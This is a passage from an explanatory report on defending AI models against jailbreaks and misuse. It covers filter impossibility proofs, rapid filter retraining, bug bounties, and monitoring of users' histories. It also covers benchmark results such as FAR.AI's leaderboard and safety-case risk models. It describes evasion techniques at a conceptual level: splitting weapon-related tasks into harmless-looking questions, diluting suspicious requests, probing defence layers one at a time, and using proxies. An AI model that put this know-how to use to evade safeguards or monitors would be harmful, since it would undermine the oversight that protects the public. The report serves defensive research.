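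Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence of this kind makes the system less useful. A toxicology student may ask for a fact that would also rule out half of the attacker's candidates. That fact would give the attacker 1 bit of information, so an answer limited to 0.1 bits can't state it plainly, whoever is asking. The developer has to make the system refuse, answer vaguely or introduce random errors. This loss of usefulness might be acceptable for protecting a few narrow secrets, but in a subject like biology, where ordinary facts bear on dangerous questions, a strict limit would remove much of what researchers need.

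### What the impossibility results assume

Sarah Ball and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no efficient input filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof assumes that the filter has less computing power than the model, which in principle lets an attacker encode a request that the model can read but the filter can't. It also assumes that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The paper also identifies a setting in which filtering the model's answers is impractical.

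The power gap between filter and model is realistic, because companies deliberately use small filters to save money. But the theorem proves only that some models are vulnerable, and developers have several possible responses. They could have the filter refuse any text it can't interpret, though this would also block users who have good reasons to send such text. They could also run a filter as powerful as the model on suspicious exchanges. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model aren't sufficient, which is a reason to look inside it, as Anthropic's probes do. Their result leaves open whether such probes work.

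*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the more sweeping claim that for any policy, some prompts will get past it, whatever the AI system's architecture. The paper reaches this conclusion by extending Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

The proof uses Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. It considers the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt and n is a large number. For any n, this is true of infinitely many prompts, because there are only finitely many short programs. Suppose a checker could prove the statement for one of them. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a case, and print that prompt. The program only has to contain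 n and some fixed instructions. If n is a million, writing it down takes about 20 bits, so the program is far shorter than n bits. This contradicts the statement that every program that prints the prompt is longer than n bits, so the checker can't prove it.

This argument is valid for the statement it uses, but that statement is about the length of computer programs. A filter has to recognise whether a prompt is harmful, which doesn't require finding the length of the shortest program that prints it, and the proof doesn't show that any harmful prompt is unrecognisable. A filter that blocks every prompt is useless, but no jailbreak gets past it, so no theorem can show that every filter lets some harmful prompt through. A convincing impossibility result would have to require that the filter also accept legitimate requests.

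Vassilev's informal argument is stronger. Language is ambiguous, a policy has a finite number of rules, and attackers keep finding new ways to make a harmful request look innocent. This is a good reason to expect filters to fail sometimes, but it is based on experience so far and is not a proof.

### An attack can exist and still be expensive

Even a sound impossibility result usually shows only that a successful attack exists. An attacker also has to find it, and the search may take more time or computing power than he has. Ordinary encryption depends on this difference. Anyone can break a cipher with a 128-bit key by trying every key, so the cipher cannot be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, and a machine that tried a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to go through them. Cryptographers therefore include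 a limit on the attacker's computing power in their definitions of security.

Vassilev similarly argues that the proof doesn't show attackers how to write a prompt that works, and that a prompt that defeated an old policy may fail against a new one. Vassilev recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks and update their policies as they find them.

Cryptographers have studied the problems behind modern ciphers for decades and can estimate how much computing the best known attack needs, but nobody has a comparable estimate for jailbreaks. The bounty programme for Anthropic's final 2026 filter system found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries, but that figure applies only to the participants and the methods they tried. A better method could succeed far more often, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed when they adapted their attacks to published defences that had looked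 strong.

Making an attack difficult also deters attackers only if each of them has to do the work. Someone who steals one encryption key can read one person's messages, but someone who finds a universal jailbreak can publish it, and everyone else can then use it with almost no effort until the developer notices and repairs the safeguard.

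## What limits the damage when an unforeseen attack succeeds?

Developers who can't prove that a safeguard will hold should expect some attack to get past it. They can still limit the harm without predicting the attack, as long as they can recognise its results. To do so, they need to notice the breach, close it, and restrict what each attacker gains in the meantime.

### How long does the gap stay open?

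The harm from a single jailbreak is roughly

harm = rate of misuse × (time to detect + time to repair) × harm per use

Suppose people use a published jailbreak 100 times a day to write scam messages, and each use costs victims $50. If the developer takes ten days to notice the jailbreak and another four to repair the filter, victims lose 100 × 14 × $50 = $70,000. Halving the repair time would save them $10,000, while halving the detection time would save them $25,000.

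The formula is less helpful for rare catastrophes. Suppose that, on average, one person every 100 days would use an open jailbreak to prepare a mass-casualty attack. If the jailbreak stays open for 14 days, the chance that at least one person does so is 13%. Closing it within two days lowers the chance to 2%, but a terrorist who discovers the jailbreak himself and tells nobody may get what he wants before the developer learns it exists. Xu and colleagues' patrol algorithm has a similar limit, because its guarantee covers the average over many rounds, not the worst round.

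Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rapid Response* that the damage depends largely on whether the attacker needs a long series of answers or only a few. It also helps if people try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model swear, before anyone uses it for something dangerous, because the developer then has a chance to notice it.

### Retraining a filter from one example

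Peng and colleagues proposed rapid response as an alternative to building a filter that never fails. Their most effective version has three steps:

1. The developer collects one or more successful examples of a new kind of jailbreak.
2. A language model summarises how the example works and writes about 1,000 similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests.
3. The developer retrains the input filter on these attacks and on harmless requests, then adjusts its threshold so that it refuses about as often as before.

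The researchers tested this with six kinds of jailbreak and three language models. After one example of each kind, the retrained filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions it had not seen by a factor of more than 15. Without generated attacks, the average success rate across the original and altered sets was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when the researchers generated 1,000 per kind. A simpler method, which searched requests for fixed text patterns, also worked well against the original attacks but lost much more of its effect than the filter did against the altered ones.

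These results cover only the repair. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak by reviewing answers afterwards, and they didn't measure how long that takes. They also chose the altered attacks in advance, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knows how the developer responds might design an attack to exploit the response.

### Repairing a filter in production

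Later evidence comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company that uses a similar procedure in a commercial filter. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the company, describe the procedure in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmless. Many of the harmless ones resemble the attack in form or subject, so that the filter doesn't simply learn to block a style or topic.

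The system retrains the filter on part of this batch and on the data from earlier threats. It scores the retrained filter from 0 to 100, counting both missed attacks and false alarms. It releases the new version only if the score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

Between April and June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threats, and the system handled 14 of them without further help. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. Repairs for the six threats detailed in the paper took 16 to 24 hours each, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Previously, the team could handle only three or four new threats a month.

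Those times start when staff begin to confirm a threat, so they leave out the time it went unnoticed. Sangfor learns of many threats from customers, its own testers and security forums. It also has software that groups unusual conversations and alerts staff once a group contains 30. That could work for a scam that hundreds of people attempt, but someone who wants help with a single weapon may never have 30 similar conversations. The system also handles only single requests and answers, not longer conversations.

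Repairing one gap also did little to close the next. On the second of the six threats, the filter scored 22 at the start, 25 after the first repair, and 99 after the repair for that threat. On the last threat, its score rose from 58 to 69 over the first five repairs, then to 97 when the system trained on that threat.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a filter designed to detect new attacks automatically by flagging requests that differ from its training data. In a comparison by Ming and colleagues, the filter never detected two of the six threats, both involving misinformation, because the requests looked like ordinary text.

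Hurried repairs can also do damage. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) warns that security companies have accidentally released updates that caused enough false alarms to break customers' critical systems. The paper's system lets developers release simple detection rules quickly, while retrained models go through more testing. The developers also run each new version alongside the old one instead of replacing it.

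### Bug bounties and account bans

A developer can detect jailbreaks sooner by running a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. If an honest researcher reports a jailbreak before an attacker finds it, the developer may be able to fix it before anyone misuses it. Suppose ten people would find the same jailbreak, in random order, and one of them is malicious. There is a 90% chance that an honest person finds it first. But if the attacker uses a method that none of the others would think of, their reports don't help. Bounty participants can also miss jailbreaks that experts would find. Expert red teamers later found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's two-stage filter that bounty participants had missed.

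After the Amazon report on Fable 5, Anthropic opened a reporting programme on HackerOne, a platform for security researchers, and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is also drafting a way to decide which reports are most urgent. The current proposal has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
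- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- how easily other people can find or obtain it

In the formula for harm, the first criterion affects the harm per use, the last two affect the rate of misuse, and the second can affect both. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It says the Amazon technique was a minor case, because many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

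That case provides little evidence of how fast Anthropic could repair a filter while people were using the model. Anthropic announced the improved filter on 30 June, 18 days after a government order led it to suspend access. During the suspension, the general public could not exploit the bypass or use the model for anything else.

Banning an account can lower the rate of misuse, even though it doesn't fix the jailbreak. How much it helps depends on how hard the account is to replace. The operator who resold Claude to virologists returned within days of a ban.

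### Watching a user's whole history

An attacker can also avoid detection by splitting a harmful task into questions that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tests how much this helps the attacker and whether a defender can detect it. The attacker has a weak model that answers anything and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. He asks the strong model the harmless-looking questions and has the weak model combine the answers.

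Brown and colleagues needed questions that would show a real gain from using the strong model. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept those that strong unguarded models agreed on, a safety-trained model refused, and weak models usually got wrong. This left only 50 multiple-choice questions on biology, along with some on cybersecurity. The table shows the share of the biology questions that an attacker got right.

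| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Task divided into questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Dividing the task helped most against GPT-5, which resisted ordinary jailbreaks best. Part of the 50.6% is luck, since guessing would get some answers right, and answering 50 multiple-choice questions falls far short of building a weapon. Brown and colleagues also treated agreement among strong models as a sign that an answer was correct. The result is still good evidence that a low jailbreak rate doesn't show how much help an attacker can get.

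The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. An ordinary filter that read one request at a time scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the divided tasks. After they trained it on examples of each attack, those scores rose to 0.89 and 0.76.

A defence with memory judges a user's requests together instead of one at a time. The simplest version reads only the most recent requests, but an attacker can dilute the evidence by also asking many harmless questions. If he spreads 10 suspicious requests evenly through a total of 400, a window of 100 contains only two or three of them. Brown and colleagues therefore had their defence store each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old, and show them to a model together. All 10 would stay in that store if they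 looked more suspicious than nearly all the harmless ones.

Memory raised the small filter's AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, but raised it from 0.71 to 0.86 when a larger model made the judgement. The larger model presumably gained more because recognising a plan from scattered questions takes more reasoning than scoring them one by one. Dilution still caused many more false alarms with every detector tested.

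The harmless users in this test also asked biology questions, so they were harder to tell apart from attackers than most real users would be. But real attackers are much rarer, so each alarm is more likely to be false. The defence also needs to link all of a person's requests to one identity. An attacker with ten accounts could leave a tenth of the evidence in each, so monitoring works best with the identity checks that developers use for vetted access.

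### Layers that fail for different reasons

Developers also combine safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, a strategy known as defence in depth. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. The first layer is training, followed by filters in the product, monitoring after release, and finally society's ability to resist harm and recover from it.

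Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. If they all miss the same attacks, together they still miss 10%, and two of the layers add nothing.

Even a partial overlap between the layers' failures removes most of the benefit. Suppose half of each layer's misses come from one kind of disguise that none of the layers detects, and the other half are independent. About 5% of attacks then get through, 50 times as many as with fully independent failures. The 5% figure assumes that attackers pick their disguises at random. An attacker who adapts to the defence will look for the disguise that gets past all three layers and use it every time.

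An attacker can search faster if he knows which layer stopped him. If three independent layers each miss 10% of attempts, he needs about 1,000 random attempts on average to get past all of them at once. If he can work on one layer at a time and keep what worked, he needs about 30. Giving the same refusal whichever layer stopped him makes it harder to work on them one at a time.

Three filters trained on the same jailbreaks are likely to share weaknesses. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, suggests several ways to make monitors differ. Developers could build them on different models, vary their training data, show some only the request or only the answer, and randomly paraphrase or omit parts of the text. Human auditors would then check the exchanges that looked most suspicious.

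A monitor given less information is harder to fool with a single trick, but it is also worse at its normal task, as Redwood Research acknowledges. Anthropic's separate input and output filters had this weakness because each saw only half the conversation. Anthropic's later pairing of a filter with a probe may be the better design, because the two work differently and both can use the whole conversation.

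### Can developers manage without a robust model?

Redwood Research argued in its essay that a company could prevent catastrophic misuse even if its models remained as easy to jailbreak as GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were current at the time. The argument depends on attackers needing many requests. A small group of non-experts trying to make a biological weapon would probably need at least hundreds of answers, and the company has to catch only one of their requests.

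Under the proposal, a company removes biology from its main model's training data and offers a separate biology model to people who have proved their identity, for example with a passport. Different kinds of monitors check every exchange, and experts review the most suspicious ones. If they find evidence of bioterrorism, the company bans the user and informs the FBI. It also permanently bans users who only attempt a jailbreak.

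In Redwood Research's example, reviewers can read 0.1% of exchanges, and a harmful request has a 5% chance of being one they read. If each harmful request has the same independent chance, the probability of catching the attacker within n harmful requests is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Harmful requests needed | Chance of catching the attacker first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

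The conclusion therefore depends on how much help an attacker needs. Redwood Research calls this a possible crux, because a model that occasionally gives a very good idea might be dangerous after 1 to 30 requests. More capable models may also give the same help in fewer requests.

It matters just as much that the chances of catching each request are independent. If one attacker in ten has a disguise that the monitors never detect, and the average chance of catching a request is still 5%, the company catches only about 90% of attackers who need 100 requests. Dividing the task can also lower the chance of catching each request. If that chance is 0.5%, the company catches 39% of attackers within 100 requests. The monitors in the proposal might see some of a user's earlier requests, and the results on covert misuse suggest that this feature is more important than the essay implies.

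A safeguard that catches almost every attacker could also miss one if enough people try. If 200 people tried and the company caught each with a probability of 99.4%, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. Redwood Research proposes setting a limit in advance. For example, if more than three FBI investigations were open, the company would have to shut the service down or make it substantially more reliable.

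The essay accepts a lower standard for cybercrime, where AI mainly makes hackers' work cheaper. It suggests that damage might stay below $100 million if hackers get no more than about 100,000 harmful requests past the safeguards, or about $1,000 of damage per request. The formula for harm suits cybercrime well because the company can measure misuse and tighten its controls before the total becomes too large.

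In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) is much more pessimistic. He considers guardrails modestly effective for models that run on a company's own servers, but thinks stopping sophisticated users is impractical. Developers and jailbreakers are in an arms race that he doesn't expect to end soon. Attackers can also avoid guardrails by using open models, and a released model that resists retraining today may not resist better methods later.

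Rescorla therefore wants governments to concentrate on what attackers do with AI's help. For weapons, that means restricting the materials, watching for attempts to buy them, and checking orders for synthetic biological agents. For cyber attacks, he prioritizes securing critical systems and widely used open-source software.

The two arguments overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Neither relies on a model that resists every jailbreak, and Redwood Research says its plan does nothing about open models. Rescorla and Redwood Research disagree about what a company can achieve on its own servers. In the arms race Rescorla describes, attackers can keep trying until something works, whereas Redwood Research would use bans and prosecution to limit how often they can try. Rescorla notes that Chinese AI laboratories extracting data from Claude used proxy networks and mixed in harmless queries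 to avoid detection. This shows that determined groups can get around controls on ordinary accounts, but it is weaker evidence against a small biology service that checks passports.

How much that service would achieve depends on whether attackers can get similar help elsewhere. In cybersecurity, Rescorla cites evidence that open models already have comparable abilities, so controls on one company's model can do little more than delay some attackers. He is less certain about biological and chemical weapons, because it isn't clear how much a lack of knowledge holds attackers back. If these attackers need many hours of advice that only the best hosted models can give, Redwood Research's plan could prevent attacks that open models wouldn't make possible.

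Controls on materials work no matter which model the attacker used, as long as the attacker can't make or obtain the materials another way. Software attacks face fewer physical obstacles, and Rescorla expects attackers to find and exploit many vulnerabilities before defenders can install patches.

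## How can a safeguard be tested without knowing the attack?

A company that has installed filters, monitoring and access checks needs to know whether they will stop attackers, including those whose methods nobody has seen. It wants to claim that these safeguards stop every attack, but testers can try only the attacks they know or can invent. Even a thousand failed jailbreaks therefore can't prove the claim, though one successful jailbreak would disprove it. How strongly the failures support the claim depends on who chose the attacks and how they chose them.

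### Fixed tests and testers who adapt

The simplest test uses a fixed list of attacks. Scale AI's *Fortress* contains just over 1,000 prompts in which experts try to get a model's help with weapons, terrorism or crime. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart, so the test also measures false refusals. Scale AI has published 500 of the prompts and withholds others to keep them out of models' training data. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public tests with the company's own test of common adversarial techniques. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would pass any jailbreak test.

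A fixed test gives every model the same prompts, so a customer can compare two models, and a developer can compare two versions of a filter. But a developer who sees which prompts got through can fix the filter for only those prompts. Suppose a filter misses 50 of 1,000 prompts and the developer retrains it on those 50. The next test may show no misses, even if attackers' other methods work as well as before. Sangfor's experience suggests this happens in practice, because repairing its filter against one threat barely improved its score on the next.

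Adaptive red teamers can test a safeguard without knowing the attack in advance. They see what it blocks and change their approach, as an attacker would. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used this method to break most of the published defences they tried.

Results from adaptive testing are harder to compare, because they depend on the testers' skill, how much time they have and what they know about the system. Two companies could report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, even if one hired specialists for a year and the other ran a weekend competition.

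### Measuring the effort to break a safeguard

Test results are more informative if testers record how many hours, queries or dollars they spent before they succeeded. This doesn't require a list of attacks, because any method that works counts. The defender can also compare the result with a capability bound. Suppose red teamers need 400 hours on average to find a jailbreak, and the defender assumes that attackers are equally skilled but have only 40 hours. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, an attacker still succeeds about 10% of the time despite the tenfold margin.

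Unsuccessful testing also gives an estimate of how long a jailbreak takes to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours of testing Anthropic's final 2026 filter system. If finding one took less than about 570 hours on average, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. This again assumes a constant chance of success per hour, and it applies only to people who work as those testers did.

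Anyone who reports a success rate should also say how many attempts the attacker had. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks in tests by the AI safety startup Gray Swan. If each attack had the same independent chance of succeeding, 150 attacks would compromise it about 21% of the time. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

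### A thousand random jailbreaks

FAR.AI, which proposed the minimum standard for safeguards, combined a large fixed test with an estimate of cost. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, its researchers collected and adapted 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. These combine into more than 100 million variants. The researchers drew 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced red teamer wrote another 500 by choosing combinations that tend to work.

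In July 2026, FAR.AI researchers tried all 1,500 attack variants on Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The test requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers first tried each variant on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. They tested the remaining variants on 24 requests and then on the full set of 72. They called a variant universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

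| Model | Universal among 1,000 random variants | Universal among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The difference between the two pairs of models is far too large to be luck. However, FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 by describing it as working in every domain. The full report counts jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain, and neither search found one for Grok 4.5 in biology.

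Even the biology result is weaker evidence than it looks, because FAR.AI's automatic judges missed many successful jailbreaks. The judges rated each answer's compliance, relevance and amount of expected harmful content. Reviewers then read 600 of the answers and found that the judges had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If the judges missed that share of every jailbreak's successes, a variant would need to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% score that counts as universal. In biology the judges missed a third, so even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 67%.

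The misses are probably distributed less evenly than that, since a complete answer is easier to recognise than a borderline one. Ten expert variants did reach the threshold in biology against an earlier model, Grok 4.3. FAR.AI acknowledges that it may have undercounted jailbreaks but says this doesn't affect the comparison between models. That seems right for the strongest models. The reviewers read 100 randomly chosen attempts on each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreak that the judges had missed.

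The reviewers were red teamers without weapons expertise, and they checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, not whether it was correct. The counts therefore measure how often the safeguards failed to stop a detailed answer, which may not reflect how much those answers would help someone build a weapon.

### What no successes can rule out

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,000 random variants. If a share p of all variants were universal jailbreaks, the chance that 1,000 random draws would include none is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

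(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, which means p ≈ 0.3%

Statisticians often shorten this calculation to the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at about 3 divided by the number of trials. Here that is 3/1,000, and 0.3% of 100 million variants is 300,000. The true number could be zero, but the test can't rule out several hundred thousand working jailbreaks. (The figure is approximate, because FAR.AI spread its draws evenly across 23 basic strategies instead of giving every variant the same chance.)

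More testing only slowly lowers the upper limit on how many variants could work. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1,000 of the 100 million variants work, the researchers would have to test about 300,000 without finding one that does. If only one variant works, they would have to test 95 million to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The limit also applies only to combinations of FAR.AI's 67 building blocks. A jailbreak that uses a new idea isn't among those 100 million combinations, so randomly sampling them can't give a probability for it, however large the sample. The event trees for bioterrorism had the same problem, because they couldn't account for a pathogen that the analysts had left out.

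### Why attackers don't behave like random samples

A random sample estimates how common working jailbreaks are, but an attacker doesn't choose variants at random. The expert's variants succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones against Grok 4.5 and about 26 times as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone choosing at random would need to try about 56 variants on average to find a universal jailbreak for Gemini, while the expert needed about two.

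The expert also had to spread the 500 variants evenly across the 23 basic strategies and didn't adjust them to any particular model. An attacker could use only the strategy that works best against one model.

This makes the expert's failures against the two strongest models more informative than the random ones. If expertise raises the success rate on these models twelvefold, as it did on Grok, then 500 expert failures are as informative as about 6,000 random ones, and the limit falls from 300,000 working variants to about 50,000. But the factor of 12 comes from a weak model, and all 500 variants came from one person, who may have missed something another expert would have tried.

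Random tests take little effort and can still show a developer which domains need work. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and the five domains, the random and expert success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means that both ranked the combinations identically. However, the random success rate should not be read as an attacker's chance of success.

FAR.AI left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack according to how the model responds, because they cost too much to run on this scale. It says these methods can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore show resistance to fixed attacks made from familiar parts, but an attacker with money and patience would probably try other methods.

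### What a price leaves out

FAR.AI got the $58 and $278 by dividing what it spent on each model's random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It also estimated what an attacker would pay to find one jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable:

cost ≈ price of one attempt × candidates tried before a success × attempts per candidate

The second term falls when successful jailbreaks are common and rises when many of them are minor variations on one idea. The third term depends on how the attacker tests his candidates. For its main estimate, FAR.AI assumes that he tries each one on eight requests, then confirms only the promising ones on about 100. Under that assumption, finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $102 in chemistry and $206 in cybersecurity. If he skips the first check and tests every candidate fully, the costs rise to $719 and $954.

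An effort measure therefore still depends on some assumptions about the attacker's strategy. The same safeguards can look several times as expensive to break if the tester assumes a clumsy attacker. When FAR.AI varied the settings behind its estimates, the dollar amounts changed but the ranking of the models did not, so the estimates are more reliable for comparing models than for predicting what real attackers would pay.

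The $14,000 figure for the strongest models needs similar care. FAR.AI calculated it from the rule of three, so it corresponds to a success rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, a random searcher would need about 330 candidates on average, but about one in ten would succeed within the first 35, after spending roughly $1,500.

The calculation includes only the price of using the model and assumes that the attacker already has tools like FAR.AI's. An attacker without them would need time to build them. He might also lose his account or be investigated, and either risk could deter him far more than a bill of a few hundred dollars.

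### From effort to risk

If a jailbreak takes 400 hours to find, a company deciding whether to release the model still needs to know how many people would spend that long and what they could do afterwards. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe how a hypothetical developer could connect the time a jailbreak takes to the release decision. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in the setting where people will use it.

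The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, worked on the paper with Redwood Research and others. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the argument has these steps:

1. Red teamers attack the safeguards, and the developer estimates how much effort a malicious user would need to evade them. Testing everything at once is often impractical, so the developer can test the parts separately and combine the results.
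2. The developer enters this estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how far the safeguards would dissuade people from real misuse. The model also needs a threat model and the results of tests that measure the AI system's dangerous capabilities.
3. The uplift model produces an overall estimate of risk, and the developer checks that it is below a limit set in advance.
4. After release, the developer keeps updating the estimate, for example with results from a bug bounty. If the risk becomes unacceptable, it improves the safeguards or changes how it offers the model.

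In the first step, adding up the hours for separate layers can overstate the total effort, because one disguise may defeat several of them.

The second step brings back assumptions about the attacker. The developer has to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how skilled they are. A model much simpler than the one Clymer and colleagues use is enough to show how much depends on these estimates:

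expected additional attacks per year = N × (1 − e^(−kh/T)) × u

N is the number of people who try each year, and h is the number of hours each of them is willing to spend. T is the average time red teamers needed to find a jailbreak, and k is how fast attackers work compared with red teamers. The middle term is the chance that an attacker finds a jailbreak before giving up, and u is how much a jailbroken model raises the attacker's chance of carrying out a successful attack.

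Suppose 50 people try each year, and each spends 20 hours and works half as fast as a red teamer. Suppose also that T is 100 hours, u is 1%, and the developer has set a limit of 0.1 additional attacks per year, or one every ten years. In the table, T and u stay the same and only the assumptions about attackers change. All the numbers are invented.

| Assumption | Attackers who find a jailbreak each year | Additional attacks per year |
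|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 4.8 | 0.05 |
| 200 people try instead of 50 | 19 | 0.19 |
| Each spends 100 hours instead of 20 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Each works twice as fast as a red teamer | 16 | 0.16 |
| All three changes | 173 | 1.7 |

The original estimate is well below the limit, but changing any one of the three assumptions raises the risk above it. None of the changes would be surprising. A developer has little evidence about how many people want to misuse its model, and attackers may work faster as they get better tools.

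The example also assumes that each attacker works alone. Together, the original 50 attackers do the equivalent of 500 hours of red teaming a year, so the chance that at least one finds a jailbreak is over 99%. If that person published it on the first day and nobody repaired the safeguard, the other 49 could use it without searching. The risk would then be about 0.5 attacks per year, ten times the original estimate. In practice, the increase depends on how soon someone publishes a jailbreak and how fast the developer responds, so a safety case based on effort also has to include repair times.

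A developer can depend less on these guesses by running the calculation backwards, as RAND's analysts do with policies. If he can't rule out the attackers in the last row, he can calculate how strong the safeguards would have to be to keep even that risk below the limit. T would have to be about 3,900 hours instead of 100. That may be unachievable, but then the developer knows that the argument for release depends on a claim about attackers as well as on the strength of the safeguards.

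Clymer and colleagues' method lets critics see which input they dispute. AISI links to an interactive version of the uplift model, so a critic who thinks attackers are more persistent can change that input and see the result. If a company reports only the number of hours of red teaming, readers have to guess what those hours mean for the public. AISI presents the safety case as one possible approach. A developer might instead argue that a model can't do serious harm even without safeguards, or invest in making society more resilient to attacks.

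### Keeping the estimate current

AISI expects new methods of evasion to appear after release and more people to try them, so an estimate made on the first day will go out of date. Suppose the developer in the example runs a bounty programme and a participant finds a jailbreak after 25 hours. If the true average had fallen to 25 hours, the risk under the original assumptions would be 0.16 attacks per year, which is above the limit. But one quick success doesn't establish that the average has fallen, because even with an average of 100 hours, a first success would come within 25 hours about 22% of the time.

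The developer can wait for more evidence or tighten the safeguards immediately. Waiting might make sense for a spam filter. For a safeguard against weapons misuse, a temporary rise in false refusals probably does less harm than finding out too late that T was 25.

This kind of updating works only if people who find jailbreaks report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that researchers have no safe and reliable way to do so, even though companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which finds and reports jailbreaks. If he and Barton-Cooper are right, a developer can't treat a month without reports as evidence that the safeguards are working, because researchers may have found jailbreaks and not reported them.

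### Rating the jailbreaks that testers find

A developer that receives many jailbreak reports has to decide which to deal with first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published Version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for this purpose. Kumari reports in *Explained* that it covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises people not to rely on the ratings in the meantime.

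The framework scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four criteria, which closely resemble those in the draft Anthropic worked on with its Glasswing partners. Capability gain and capability scope measure how severe the jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely attackers are to use it. The descriptions in the table come from *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, published by Tom's Hardware. The last column gives the assumption about attackers that each score requires.

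| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | What the rater has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards | Which other tools attackers can get |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific task or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign | How varied attackers' aims are |
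| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to guide it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort | How skilled attackers are |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | How much money and access attackers have |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other three scores can move the rating, so a jailbreak that is easy to find but gives attackers nothing new can't get a high rating. A score of 0 means that ordinary security practices are enough to deal with the jailbreak, not that a developer should ignore it.

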